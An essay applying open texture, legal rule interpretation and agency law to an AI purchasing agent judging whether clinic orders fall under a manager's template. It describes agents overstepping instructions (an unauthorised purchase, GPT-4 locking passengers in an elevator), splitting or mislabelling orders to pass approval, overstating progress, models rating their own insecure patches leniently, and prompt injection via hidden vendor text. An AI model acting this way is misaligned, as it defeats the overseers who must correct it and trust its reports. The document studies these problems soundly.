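The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability" (1945). His German term meant the porosity of concepts, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits William Kneale with the English one. In *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), Shapiro and Roberts say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann gave the example of an animal that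 looks and purrs like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and nothing in their past use of "cat" makes either answer correct.

Waismann thought that even terms that look exact have open texture. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet emit a new kind of radiation. The clinic could face a similar problem if the manager added "no latex" to the template and a vendor then started selling gloves made from a different plant's rubber, without the proteins that cause most latex allergies. Whether such gloves count as latex never mattered before, so "no latex" doesn't settle whether they are allowed.

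Many philosophers would exempt "gold" from open texture because they think scientists will eventually discover what gold is. Scientists won't discover what counts as a routine supply, because that category exists for the clinic's convenience. How to classify a new case depends on what the classification is for. Shapiro and Roberts point out that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges.

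### Vagueness, ambiguity and slips

Unclear wording has other causes, and they have different remedies.

| Problem | Example from the clinic | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness: the word has no sharp boundary | The clinic buys printer paper twice a year, which may or may not be "routine" | A sharper definition, such as a minimum number of purchases a year |
| Ambiguity: the words have two settled meanings | "$5,000 an order" could limit each order form or everything bought for one need | The manager states which one was meant |
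| Drafting error: the words are clear but wrong | The manager types $50,000 instead of $5,000 | A correction |
| Open texture: nobody ever settled the case | The usual gloves are out of stock and the agent wants to buy a substitute | A new decision |

The manager already has an answer to report when the wording is ambiguous or contains a slip, but not in a case of open texture. Waismann held that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture, because a drafter doesn't know where the next gap will appear.

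Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when something people took for granted stops being true. They discuss the word "mother", an example from Simon Blackburn's philosophical dictionary. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now that these can be different women, it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. People who use the word "reorder" similarly assume that the usual product is still on sale, and that assumption fails when the nitrile gloves run out.

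Plan C is a case of open texture only if the manager never considered substitutes. If the manager had decided against them but forgot to write that down, the omission is a drafting error. Open texture also differs from not knowing a fact. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that doesn't know about the recall in plan D can look it up, but in plan C it may know everything about the gloves and still not know whether buying them is a "reorder".

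### Vehicles in the park

The best-known discussion of the problem in law is Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but less clearly a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, since otherwise people couldn't use it to communicate. The word also has a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction can't settle these, so "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". Hart added that someone has to take responsibility for the decision, and that whether it is a good one depends on some idea of what the law ought to be. His argument supports calling a membership check a review, but only for plans in the penumbra.

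Hart was answering the legal realists, American critics who stressed how uncertain legal rules are. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought many of them had studied too many difficult appeals and so underestimated how often rules work without trouble. An organisation that judges its template by the orders people argue about would make the same mistake, because most orders look like plan A.

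The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked the idea of a core. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in an apparently clear case, without considering the rule's purpose. According to Schauer, Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in the rule, which may differ from what its drafters had in mind.

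Schauer has defended following a rule's text even when the result seems wrong. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) summarizes his case. Reading a rule takes less time and effort than working out the best result each time. It may also produce fewer mistakes overall, because finding the best result is harder and people get it wrong more often. People who disagree about what is good can still predict what a clearly worded rule requires.

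### Three readings of the latex gloves

On Hart's view, plan C is in the penumbra. The latex gloves come from a listed vendor, cost less than $5,000 and do the same job as the usual ones, but the clinic has never bought them. Hart's account doesn't determine whether to admit the plan, but it implies that an agent that admits it has made its own decision rather than simply applied the manager's.

Fuller's approach gives an answer once somebody has identified the template's purpose, which can be hard to do. Plan C belongs if the purpose is to keep the clinic stocked, but not if it is to spare the manager decisions that need no thought, because decisions about allergies need some thought. The second reading is more convincing, since "keep the clinic stocked" would justify almost any purchase.

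A classifier that follows the text would probably refuse plan C, because "reorder" ordinarily means ordering the same thing again. But Schauer's defence helps only if the wording settles the question. If it is unclear whether "reorder" covers substitutes, the classifier cannot decide by following the text.

The approaches differ more clearly if the facts change slightly. Suppose the clinic bought latex gloves every month until last year, when a nurse had an allergic reaction. Buying them again would be a reorder, so the text favours admitting the order even though the purpose counts against it. The purpose favours admitting an order for purple nitrile gloves, although the text counts against it because the clinic has never bought them. Hart's and Fuller's approaches also differ on Plan D. For Hart, an order for the usual gloves is in the core of the template, whether or not they have been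 recalled. For Fuller, the recalled gloves are like the truck on its pedestal, which fits the words of the rule but not their purpose.

### What people do when text and purpose conflict

Struchiner and colleagues tested how people apply such rules. In one study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to keep customers from being bothered, after one had run around barking. Each volunteer then judged whether four of eight incidents broke the rule. Nearly everyone thought a misbehaving dog did, and only 7% thought a goldfish did. A quiet dog that could pass for a toy bothered nobody, but 90% thought it broke the rule. For a guide dog, the figure was 48%.

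Another study used four rules, including bans on vehicles in a park and shoes in a house. It varied separately whether an act broke a rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. The 200 volunteers were much more likely to see a violation when someone wore brand-new shoes indoors, which broke only the text, than when someone walked in with muddy bare feet, which defeated only the purpose. Across the four rules, the predicted probability of seeing a violation was 62% for acts that broke only the text and 22% for acts that defeated only the purpose. About half the volunteers had legal training, and they showed the same pattern.

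Those cases were clear on both counts, so a study of 24 borderline cases is more relevant to unforeseen plans. In one case, a law passed after a fatal accident bans sending text messages while driving, and a driver then dictates a message to his phone and crashes. Separate groups, 175 people in all, judged whether each act broke the rule, whether it fitted the rule's words, and whether it was morally blameworthy. In these cases, where the wording was unclear, judgments of whether an act broke the rule correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments of whether it fitted the words (0.55).

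The way the question is asked also matters. In a final study with 364 people, Struchiner and colleagues asked some participants whether the act was blameworthy as well as whether it broke the rule. These participants rated acts that broke only the rule's text as clearer violations than acts that defeated only its purpose, by 4.58 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants who weren't asked about blame rated the two about equally (3.46 and 3.54). This is likely because people who can express disapproval in one answer keep it out of the other. If this carries over to templates, a form with separate questions for "Is this a sensible purchase?" and "Is it within the template?" should get more literal answers to the second.

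Volunteers recruited through social media may not be typical, but *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, also reports a widespread preference for the letter of a rule over its spirit. The survey covered more than 5,000 people in 15 countries, according to Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023). The preference was much stronger in some places than in others, and legal experts were more inclined than other people to disregard their moral view of the act. A clinic's lawyer and its head nurse might therefore judge the same gloves differently.

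Most of the rules Struchiner and colleagues used were prohibitions, whereas a template grants permission, so people may read templates differently.

### How consistently language models apply a rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often models disagree about what a written rule requires. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

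$$D = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of judges that gave answer $y$. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, $D$ is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, including one that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in over 85%. The conversations were ordinary, so most of the disagreement probably comes from broad wording rather than open texture in Waismann's strict sense. A classifier in a clinic has the same difficulty applying the word "routine".

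He and colleagues then tried redrafting the five rules that produced the most disagreement when one model applied them under 12 different interpretive instructions. Another model proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that reduced disagreement on difficult conversations. An alternative version trained the drafting model and penalised large changes to the text. On 5,000 new conversations, average disagreement fell sharply:

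- "Must respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights became "must not infringe upon" them, and disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096.
- "Must minimize overall threats to humanity" became "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

Most of the seven people who compared the selected wordings with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. In the privacy example, the new wording may help because most conversations have nothing to do with privacy. A reply about baking clearly doesn't infringe anyone's privacy, but it is unclear whether it "respects" it. The clinic's manager could similarly replace "reorder routine supplies" with "do not buy any product for the first time without asking".

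Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, though, because a template that admitted every order would produce no disagreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that redrafting a rule for consistency doesn't guarantee that it will match what its author intended.

They also kept the wording the same and gave all five models instructions on how to read it. The 12 instructions came from principles that judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On each of the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest without an instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

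Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. He and colleagues measured this by checking which reading matched the model's own judgment in cases where the broad and narrow readings gave opposite answers. A broad reading of a duty or a prohibition makes a model stricter, but a broad reading of a permission makes it more lenient. If the tendency carries over to templates, which the study didn't test, a model will tend to admit the latex gloves. The five models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters and judged chat replies, so newer models that judge agents' plans may behave differently.

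### What to do with a plan nobody foresaw

A template can include a default for such plans. The simplest is to treat them as outside the class, so that they get an ordinary individual review. The manager's approval then never extends to something the manager hadn't considered. But this default also falsely rejects some plans, including harmless ones like the purple gloves, and causes delay. If the manager is away and the clinic runs out of gloves, it may have to cancel appointments.

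The classifier could instead decide by purpose. This avoids the delay but can go badly wrong if the model takes the purpose too far. In a dialogue that He and colleagues report, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had told it about a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It eventually let them out, reasoning that keeping them longer might do more harm than good.

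The value of deciding by purpose depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a review costs $60, having a model judge an unforeseen order by purpose costs $10, and one in ten of the orders it admits is a mistake. Each admitted order then saves $50 of review, so the method saves money only if the average mistake costs less than $500. If waiting for each review would also cost the clinic $1,000 in cancelled appointments, that limit rises to $10,500.

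The remaining option is to ask the approver about the class itself. The agent would ask whether the template covers substitutes when the usual product is out of stock, and the answer would apply to later orders too. If such a ruling takes twice as much of the manager's time as a review, it saves time from the third similar order onwards. Courts similarly follow earlier decisions, and government agencies issue regulations that clarify vague statutes. But a busy manager may reply "yes, substitutes are fine" while thinking only of purple gloves, and so pre-approve latex without noticing. Recording the reason with each ruling would help. Legislatures leave records that help courts interpret statutes, but, as He and colleagues point out, the principles used to train AI models come with no comparable records.

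The clinic would probably do best to treat unforeseen plans as outside the class, and to ask for a ruling when the same question is likely to come up again. Deciding by purpose makes sense for cheap, returnable items, or when waiting would clearly do more harm than a wrong purchase.

### Recognising an unforeseen plan

These defaults depend on someone noticing that a plan is unforeseen, which itself takes interpretation. An agent that understands "routine supplies" as "whatever the clinic needs to run normally" will class the latex gloves as an ordinary purchase, so the default will never take effect. Fuller could add that even plan A looks ordinary only to someone who has an idea of what the template is for. A rule for spotting unforeseen plans wouldn't remove the problem, because by Kant's regress someone would still have to judge when that rule applies.

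The objection is sound, but some signs of an unforeseen plan are easy to detect. For example, checking for a new product code identifies plan C as unforeseen, but not plan D.

Disagreement over whether a plan is covered is another sign. The volunteers in the restaurant study agreed about the barking dog and the goldfish but split over the guide dog, where the rule's text conflicted with its purpose. A clinic could put each order to several models, or to one model under both broad and narrow instructions, and refer it to the manager whenever the answers differ. How well this would work is unknown, because He and colleagues used disagreement to find badly worded rules, not to route individual plans. It would fail where the models share a tendency. For example, if they all read permissions broadly, they could all agree to buy the latex gloves.

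## How the law decides whether an act was authorized

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who acted under general instructions stayed within them, mostly in disputes involving employees, brokers and lawyers. In agency law, the person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. To avoid confusing legal agents with AI agents, suppose for now that a human clerk places the clinic's orders under the manager's template. The clinic is the principal, and the manager gives instructions on its behalf.

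### Actual, implied and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the relevant American rules. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its restatements aren't statutes, but courts often follow them.

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants the act done. The belief has to rest on something the principal said or did. A clerk can therefore have authority for an order that the manager privately didn't want, but a clerk who honestly but unreasonably expects approval has none. Timing also matters, because a clerk's correct belief about what the manager wants may be wrong a few days later.

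Actual authority can be express or implied. Section 2.02 extends it to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In the examples from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, and someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract. The book buyer may not, however, agree to a clause that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. By the same reasoning, a clerk with authority to buy gloves couldn't accept whatever else a vendor put in the contract.

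Section 2.02 also covers unclear instructions. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the circumstances the agent has notice of. A court can therefore consider both the template's wording and its purpose, but from the clerk's point of view.

Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using account access that the user had approved weeks earlier. A human assistant who did this would have no actual authority, but the retailer never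 saw the instruction and could argue that the user's grant of access made the purchase look authorized.

### Plans B, C and D

In plan B, the clerk buys $9,000 of gloves in two orders of $4,500. If the clerk knew that the $5,000 limit was meant for the whole purchase, the clerk had no actual authority. If not, a court would consider how a reasonable clerk would have read the limit. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported a similar example from Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court. A grocer who usually keeps 200 apples tells a clerk to go to the orchard for more. In Barrett's view, the clerk has no actual authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have been more direct about such an unusual purchase. Plan B is seven and a half times the usual glove order, so this reasoning also counts against the clerk's authority to carry it out.

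The vendor could probably still make the clinic pay. The clinic has paid for the clerk's earlier orders, so a vendor that doesn't know about the limit has good reason to think the clerk is authorized to buy gloves.

The manager might also decide to keep the gloves. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify an unauthorized act by affirming it afterwards, and the act then has the same effect as if the agent had actual authority. Conduct such as putting the gloves into use can be enough. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts, so a manager who sees only a notice reading "gloves delivered" hasn't ratified a split purchase.

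When the manager ratifies one order, the template doesn't change, but the clerk may infer that the manager would accept another like it. Anthropic counted a similar inference as an error when auto mode's classifier relied on a user's earlier approval. A court might accept the clerk's inference, depending on how similar the two orders were and what the manager had said about the first.

In plan C, the clerk buys latex gloves because nitrile is out of stock. The clerk could claim implied authority because a clinic can't work without gloves. However, someone who buys supplies for a clinic presumably knows about latex allergies, and a reasonable clerk would ask first. The shortage may not give the clerk authority either. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), an English court held that a mine's manager couldn't borrow on the principal's credit, even in a sudden emergency, because borrowing wasn't a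 usual part of running a mine. Justice Neil Gorsuch discusses the case in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about tariffs.

The American Law Institute's previous restatement gave agents more authority when something unforeseen happened. If the agent couldn't practicably reach the principal, the agent could do what seemed reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. A clerk could rely on this rule if the manager was on a long flight and the clinic would otherwise have to turn patients away. An AI agent can send a message at once, so it could rely on the rule only if nobody answered in time.

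Plan D is an order for the usual gloves on the day after a recall notice. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. A clerk who has read the notice therefore has no authority to order those gloves, even if the manager hasn't revoked it, but may still buy gauze.

The clinic's template left unclear who should notice a recall. Under section 3.09, the clerk should, but only if a reasonable person in the clerk's position would have noticed it. If the notice went to the head nurse and the clerk had no reason to look for it, the authority probably continued. In Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's terms, section 3.09 works like a presumption, not a rule with an exception for recalls.

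Apparent authority doesn't end automatically when actual authority does. Under section 3.11, it lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A vendor that had also received the recall notice would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the clinic still wanted the gloves.

### The babysitter and the credit card

Barrett's grocer comes from her separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The Court held that a power to "waive or modify" rules on student aid didn't allow the Secretary of Education to cancel about $430 billion in student loans. Barrett also imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the literal instruction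 but doubted that this was a reasonable reading. She added that context could change the answer, for example if the parent had left park tickets on the counter.

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They gave each of 475 Americans a similar instruction and one of five accounts of what the babysitter did. Each person judged whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7. Tobia and colleagues later repeated the survey with 445 other people.

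| What the babysitter did | Saw a violation, first survey | Saw a violation, second survey | Reasonableness, first survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for the children | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |
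| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 85–89% | 81% | 3.32 |

(The article gives both figures for the last row of the first survey.)

Very few people thought the trip violated the instruction. Critics had objected that only parents' opinions should count, but in the second survey just 7% of parents saw a violation, as did 10% of people who had hired a babysitter.

Changing the question made much more difference. In the second survey, Tobia and colleagues also asked whether the instruction "authorized" the trip, and 15% said it did not. When asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip, 43% said no.

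None of these questions quite matches the legal test, which is what the babysitter could reasonably believe the parent wanted. The reasonableness ratings come closer and are less favourable to the babysitter. The trip scored only slightly above the midpoint of 4, and the alligator scored below it. Every account also ended with the children having fun. This may have made people more forgiving, and they would probably have answered differently if the alligator had bitten someone.

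A clinic that has a model check its orders should therefore word the question carefully. If it asks "Does this order follow the template?", the model's answer may be as permissive as those in the survey. Asking "Would the manager want this order placed today?" is closer to the legal test and will probably stop more orders.

In another experiment, with 469 people, Tobia and colleagues varied how much a man stood to lose if his bank was closed on Saturday. With more at stake, slightly fewer people thought he knew it would be open (86%, down from 95%). The stakes didn't affect whether people found the bank's written rule about its opening hours clear. If this carries over to templates, the manager can't count on readers to interpret "routine" more narrowly as orders get larger, and should set a lower limit instead.

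### Tariffs and the power to "regulate"

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a 1977 emergency law doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs. The law allows the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods. The government argued that this included tariffs of any size, for any length of time.

The majority compared the word "regulate" with the other eight verbs in the provision, such as "block" and "prohibit". Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that combining the nine verbs with their eleven objects gives 99 powers, and that none of the other 98 involves raising revenue. In other laws that delegated power over tariffs, Congress had used words such as "duty" and set limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days. In almost fifty years, no president had used this law to impose a tariff.

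The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a law permitting a ban on imports must also permit tariffs because they are milder. It considered a tax different in kind from a ban. Similarly, a template that authorizes a clerk to cancel a supply contract doesn't necessarily authorize the clerk to renegotiate its price, even though cancelling seems more drastic.

The six justices disagreed about whether they needed a special rule for extraordinary powers. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorization from Congress for highly consequential actions. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Barrett sees the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation and would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant a power.

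Gorsuch wants more explicit wording. He argues that courts have long read general grants narrowly to protect principals from agents who could exploit loose wording. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), an English court held that an agent's power to act "generally" for the principal didn't include accepting certain debts, because the document granting it didn't expressly mention them.

The clinic could adopt Gorsuch's approach as a default, so that "routine supplies" never covers an extraordinary purchase unless the template names it. The default would probably exclude plans B and C, but it would also cause false rejections, and someone would still have to decide what counts as extraordinary. Gorsuch notes that a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority, while Congress may have to overcome a president's veto to do the same. The manager can amend the template in a few minutes, so the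 clinic needs a strict default mainly for orders it can't undo.

### Acts that nobody can authorize

A separate doctrine limits the organisation's own powers. An act outside those powers is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". In the doctrine's strict form, such an act is void even if everyone in the organisation wanted it.

The leading English case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). When the company was founded, it had to state its objects, the kinds of business it could carry on. These included making railway carriages and acting as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". The directors agreed to finance a railway that a contractor named Riche would build in Belgium. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

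Riche relied on the words "general contractors". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read them together with "mechanical engineers", much as the American justices later read "regulate" with the words around it. On its own, "general contractors" could have covered any contract, including insurance. The Lords held that financing a railway was outside the company's objects, so the contract was void.

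Riche also argued that the shareholders had ratified the contract. The Lords replied that even the consent of every shareholder wouldn't have mattered, because a company can't ratify something it had no power to do. Later investors and creditors also relied on the stated objects, and the current shareholders couldn't give away that protection. The clinic's manager, by contrast, can ratify the purchase of the latex gloves because the clinic has the power to buy them.

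*Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council*, which the House of Lords decided in 1991, concerned almost 600 interest-rate swaps that the council had entered into. In a typical swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum, and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. The agreed sums in the council's swaps totalled about £6 billion, although it had borrowed only about £390 million.

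No statute mentioned swaps. The council had power to borrow, and another provision let it do anything "incidental" to its functions. The Court of Appeal thought swaps could be lawful if a council used them to manage the interest on its debts. The House of Lords disagreed and held that all of them were void. Because Parliament had regulated council borrowing in detail, the Lords found no implied power to trade in swaps. They also held that an activity isn't incidental to a function merely because it is convenient or profitable.

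Many other councils had made similar swaps, and banks that had expected to profit from them could not enforce them. The parties spent years in court over payments they had already made. The legal limit did not prevent hundreds of transactions from going ahead before anyone established that they were void, whereas a limit in payment software would have stopped the first payment.

### How objects clauses stopped excluding anything

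Company founders responded to *Ashbury* by listing every business they could think of. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a company set up to run rubber and tobacco estates had underwritten shares in an oil company. Its objects clause had about thirty paragraphs and ended with a statement that each was an independent object. The House of Lords disliked the technique but accepted it.

Half a century later, a property developer called Bell Houses had a clause allowing it to carry on any business that its directors thought could be run to advantage alongside its existing ones. In *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966), the Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring a business within the clause. If the clinic's manager wrote a template covering "any purchase that the purchasing agent considers useful", it would similarly have a written limit, but the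 agent would decide which purchases fell within it.

By then the ultra vires doctrine protected few investors, but it could still leave a supplier with an unenforceable contract if the supplier hadn't checked the other company's objects, meaning its stated purposes. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, and a restriction no longer makes an act invalid for lack of capacity. Directors who ignore a restriction can still be liable to the company. American company law made a similar change, but public bodies such as councils remain subject to ultra vires.

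When an act is wrongly classified, the reform lets the outsider keep the contract and leaves the company to take the matter up with the director who exceeded the limit.

### Who pays for a wrong classification

If the clerk wrongly treats an order as covered by the template, the loss depends on which kind of authority the clerk had:

| Situation | Must the clinic honour the order? | Who bears the loss |
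| --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk had actual authority | Yes | The clinic |
| The clerk had only apparent authority | Yes | The clinic, which may have a claim against the clerk |
| The clerk had neither, but the manager ratified the order | Yes | The clinic |
| The clerk had neither, and the manager refused to ratify | No | The vendor, which may have a claim against the clerk |
| The order was ultra vires, for example because the clinic is a public body with limited powers | No, and the manager can't ratify it | The vendor, though it may recover what it paid or delivered |

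Apparent authority puts the risk on the principal as long as the third party acted reasonably, according to EBSCO's guide. This is usually sensible, because the clinic chose the clerk and wrote the template, which the vendor can't read. The clinic can reduce the risk by telling its vendors the limits. A vendor that knows about the $5,000 limit has less excuse for accepting two $4,500 orders on the same day.

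The clerk is liable in principle because section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority. Few clerks could repay $9,000, but the clinic can dismiss or retrain the clerk.

### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

An AI purchasing agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be one, even when it acts as an intermediary. The clinic can still be held responsible for what the program does. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

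The law is less clear about what happens when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The firm thinks existing rules on unauthorized payments and cancelled contracts offer only partial guidance.

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would regulate AI agents without settling how to decide whether an act was authorized. It would let users appoint "custodial user agents" to shop and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The platforms would have to give those agents access on the same terms as the user. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the agents would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations and keep real-time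 records.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The firm analysed the bill in the summer of 2026, when it was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and expected it to change there. Luitel notes that the payment protocol AP2 also doesn't determine who bears the loss from an unauthorized act.

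The bill also borrows from agency law the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. A summary of the June draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists such a duty to the user. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can approve a class of disloyal acts in advance, but only if the agent discloses the material facts and the acts are of a kind to be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clerk could get permission this way to buy from a relative's firm. If an AI provider earned commission from glove vendors, the clinic would need similar disclosure before its approval of "listed vendors" meant much.

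A court would also have trouble applying the central test of actual authority, because it depends on what the agent could reasonably believe from the facts it had notice of. A clerk who has read a recall notice knows about the recall when placing an order, but in an AI system one component may read the notice while another places the order. Auto mode's classifier, for example, is designed not to receive the results of the agent's commands. Courts would have to decide whether the system as a whole had notice. They could hold the clinic responsible for connecting the components, but the Restatement's rules on notice assume that people are passing the information on.

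Prompt injection also makes apparent authority harder to apply. A vendor can hide text on its website that makes an AI agent order twenty boxes of gloves instead of two. That vendor couldn't reasonably believe that the clinic wanted the extra gloves. But if someone else planted the text, the vendor may be as innocent as the clinic, and either could end up with the loss.

Finally, an AI agent has no money to compensate anyone with and no job to lose. Barrett remarked that a clerk who stretches the grocer's words to their fullest "will not have a job for long". The clinic can switch off a purchasing agent that does the same, but it would need a claim against the provider to recover its money, and that claim will depend largely on the contract between them.

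## When the proposer classifies its own plan

Under agency law, a manager can approve a clerk's conflict of interest in advance only if the clerk discloses it. An AI purchasing agent that decides whether its own orders are pre-approved has a conflict of interest even if no vendor pays it commission. If it classifies latex gloves as a routine reorder, it can place the order and finish its task without waiting for the manager. Trębacz and colleagues see the same problem in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

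The agent also has more information than anyone else, including which vendors it searched for nitrile gloves and whether it looked for a latex-free substitute. It controls much of what others will see. For example, it can divide a $9,000 purchase into two orders of $4,500, or enter latex gloves on the order form as "exam gloves, monthly restock".

### Four sources of error

A proposer can misjudge its own plan for at least four reasons:

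- **Interest:** the proposer completes its task if the plan goes ahead.
- **Commitment:** having produced the plan, it judges the plan more kindly than it would judge the same plan from someone else.
- **Shared blind spots:** the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also hides it. An agent that knows nothing about latex allergies will propose latex gloves and then see nothing wrong with them.
- **Strategic misdescription:** the proposer words or arranges the plan so that it appears to fit the template.

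A proposer's interest in its plan and commitment to it can distort its judgment, even if it reports everything honestly. Misdescription matters more when a separate classifier judges the plan, because a proposer that classifies its own plan can mislead only a later auditor.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows how badly an agent can misjudge its own work. The agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users whom it couldn't reach determined whether each change had helped. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the product stayed the same or got worse. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, it kept them all, and later changes undid 19% of its best result. The paper is a preliminary draft about one agent, and its design can't separate the effects of interest from those of commitment.

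### The same action in two conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of commitment in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presented code in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the "same-turn" version, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single response. In the "previous-turn" version, the code appeared as the model's earlier response, and the user then asked for a rating.

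In one experiment, the models rated how likely patches, or proposed code changes, were to correctly fix real software problems. Each project's own tests showed whether the patches worked. Khullar and colleagues summarized the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

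| How the model met the patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| As its own response, one turn earlier | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| In the same response that produced it | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The models' ratings of their own faulty patches rose more than their ratings of their own working ones, so no change of threshold would restore the lost accuracy. If all the ratings had risen by the same amount, a developer could have corrected for it by requiring a higher rating.

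The effect can be much larger when safety is at stake. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it did so. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged its own work in the same conversation. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

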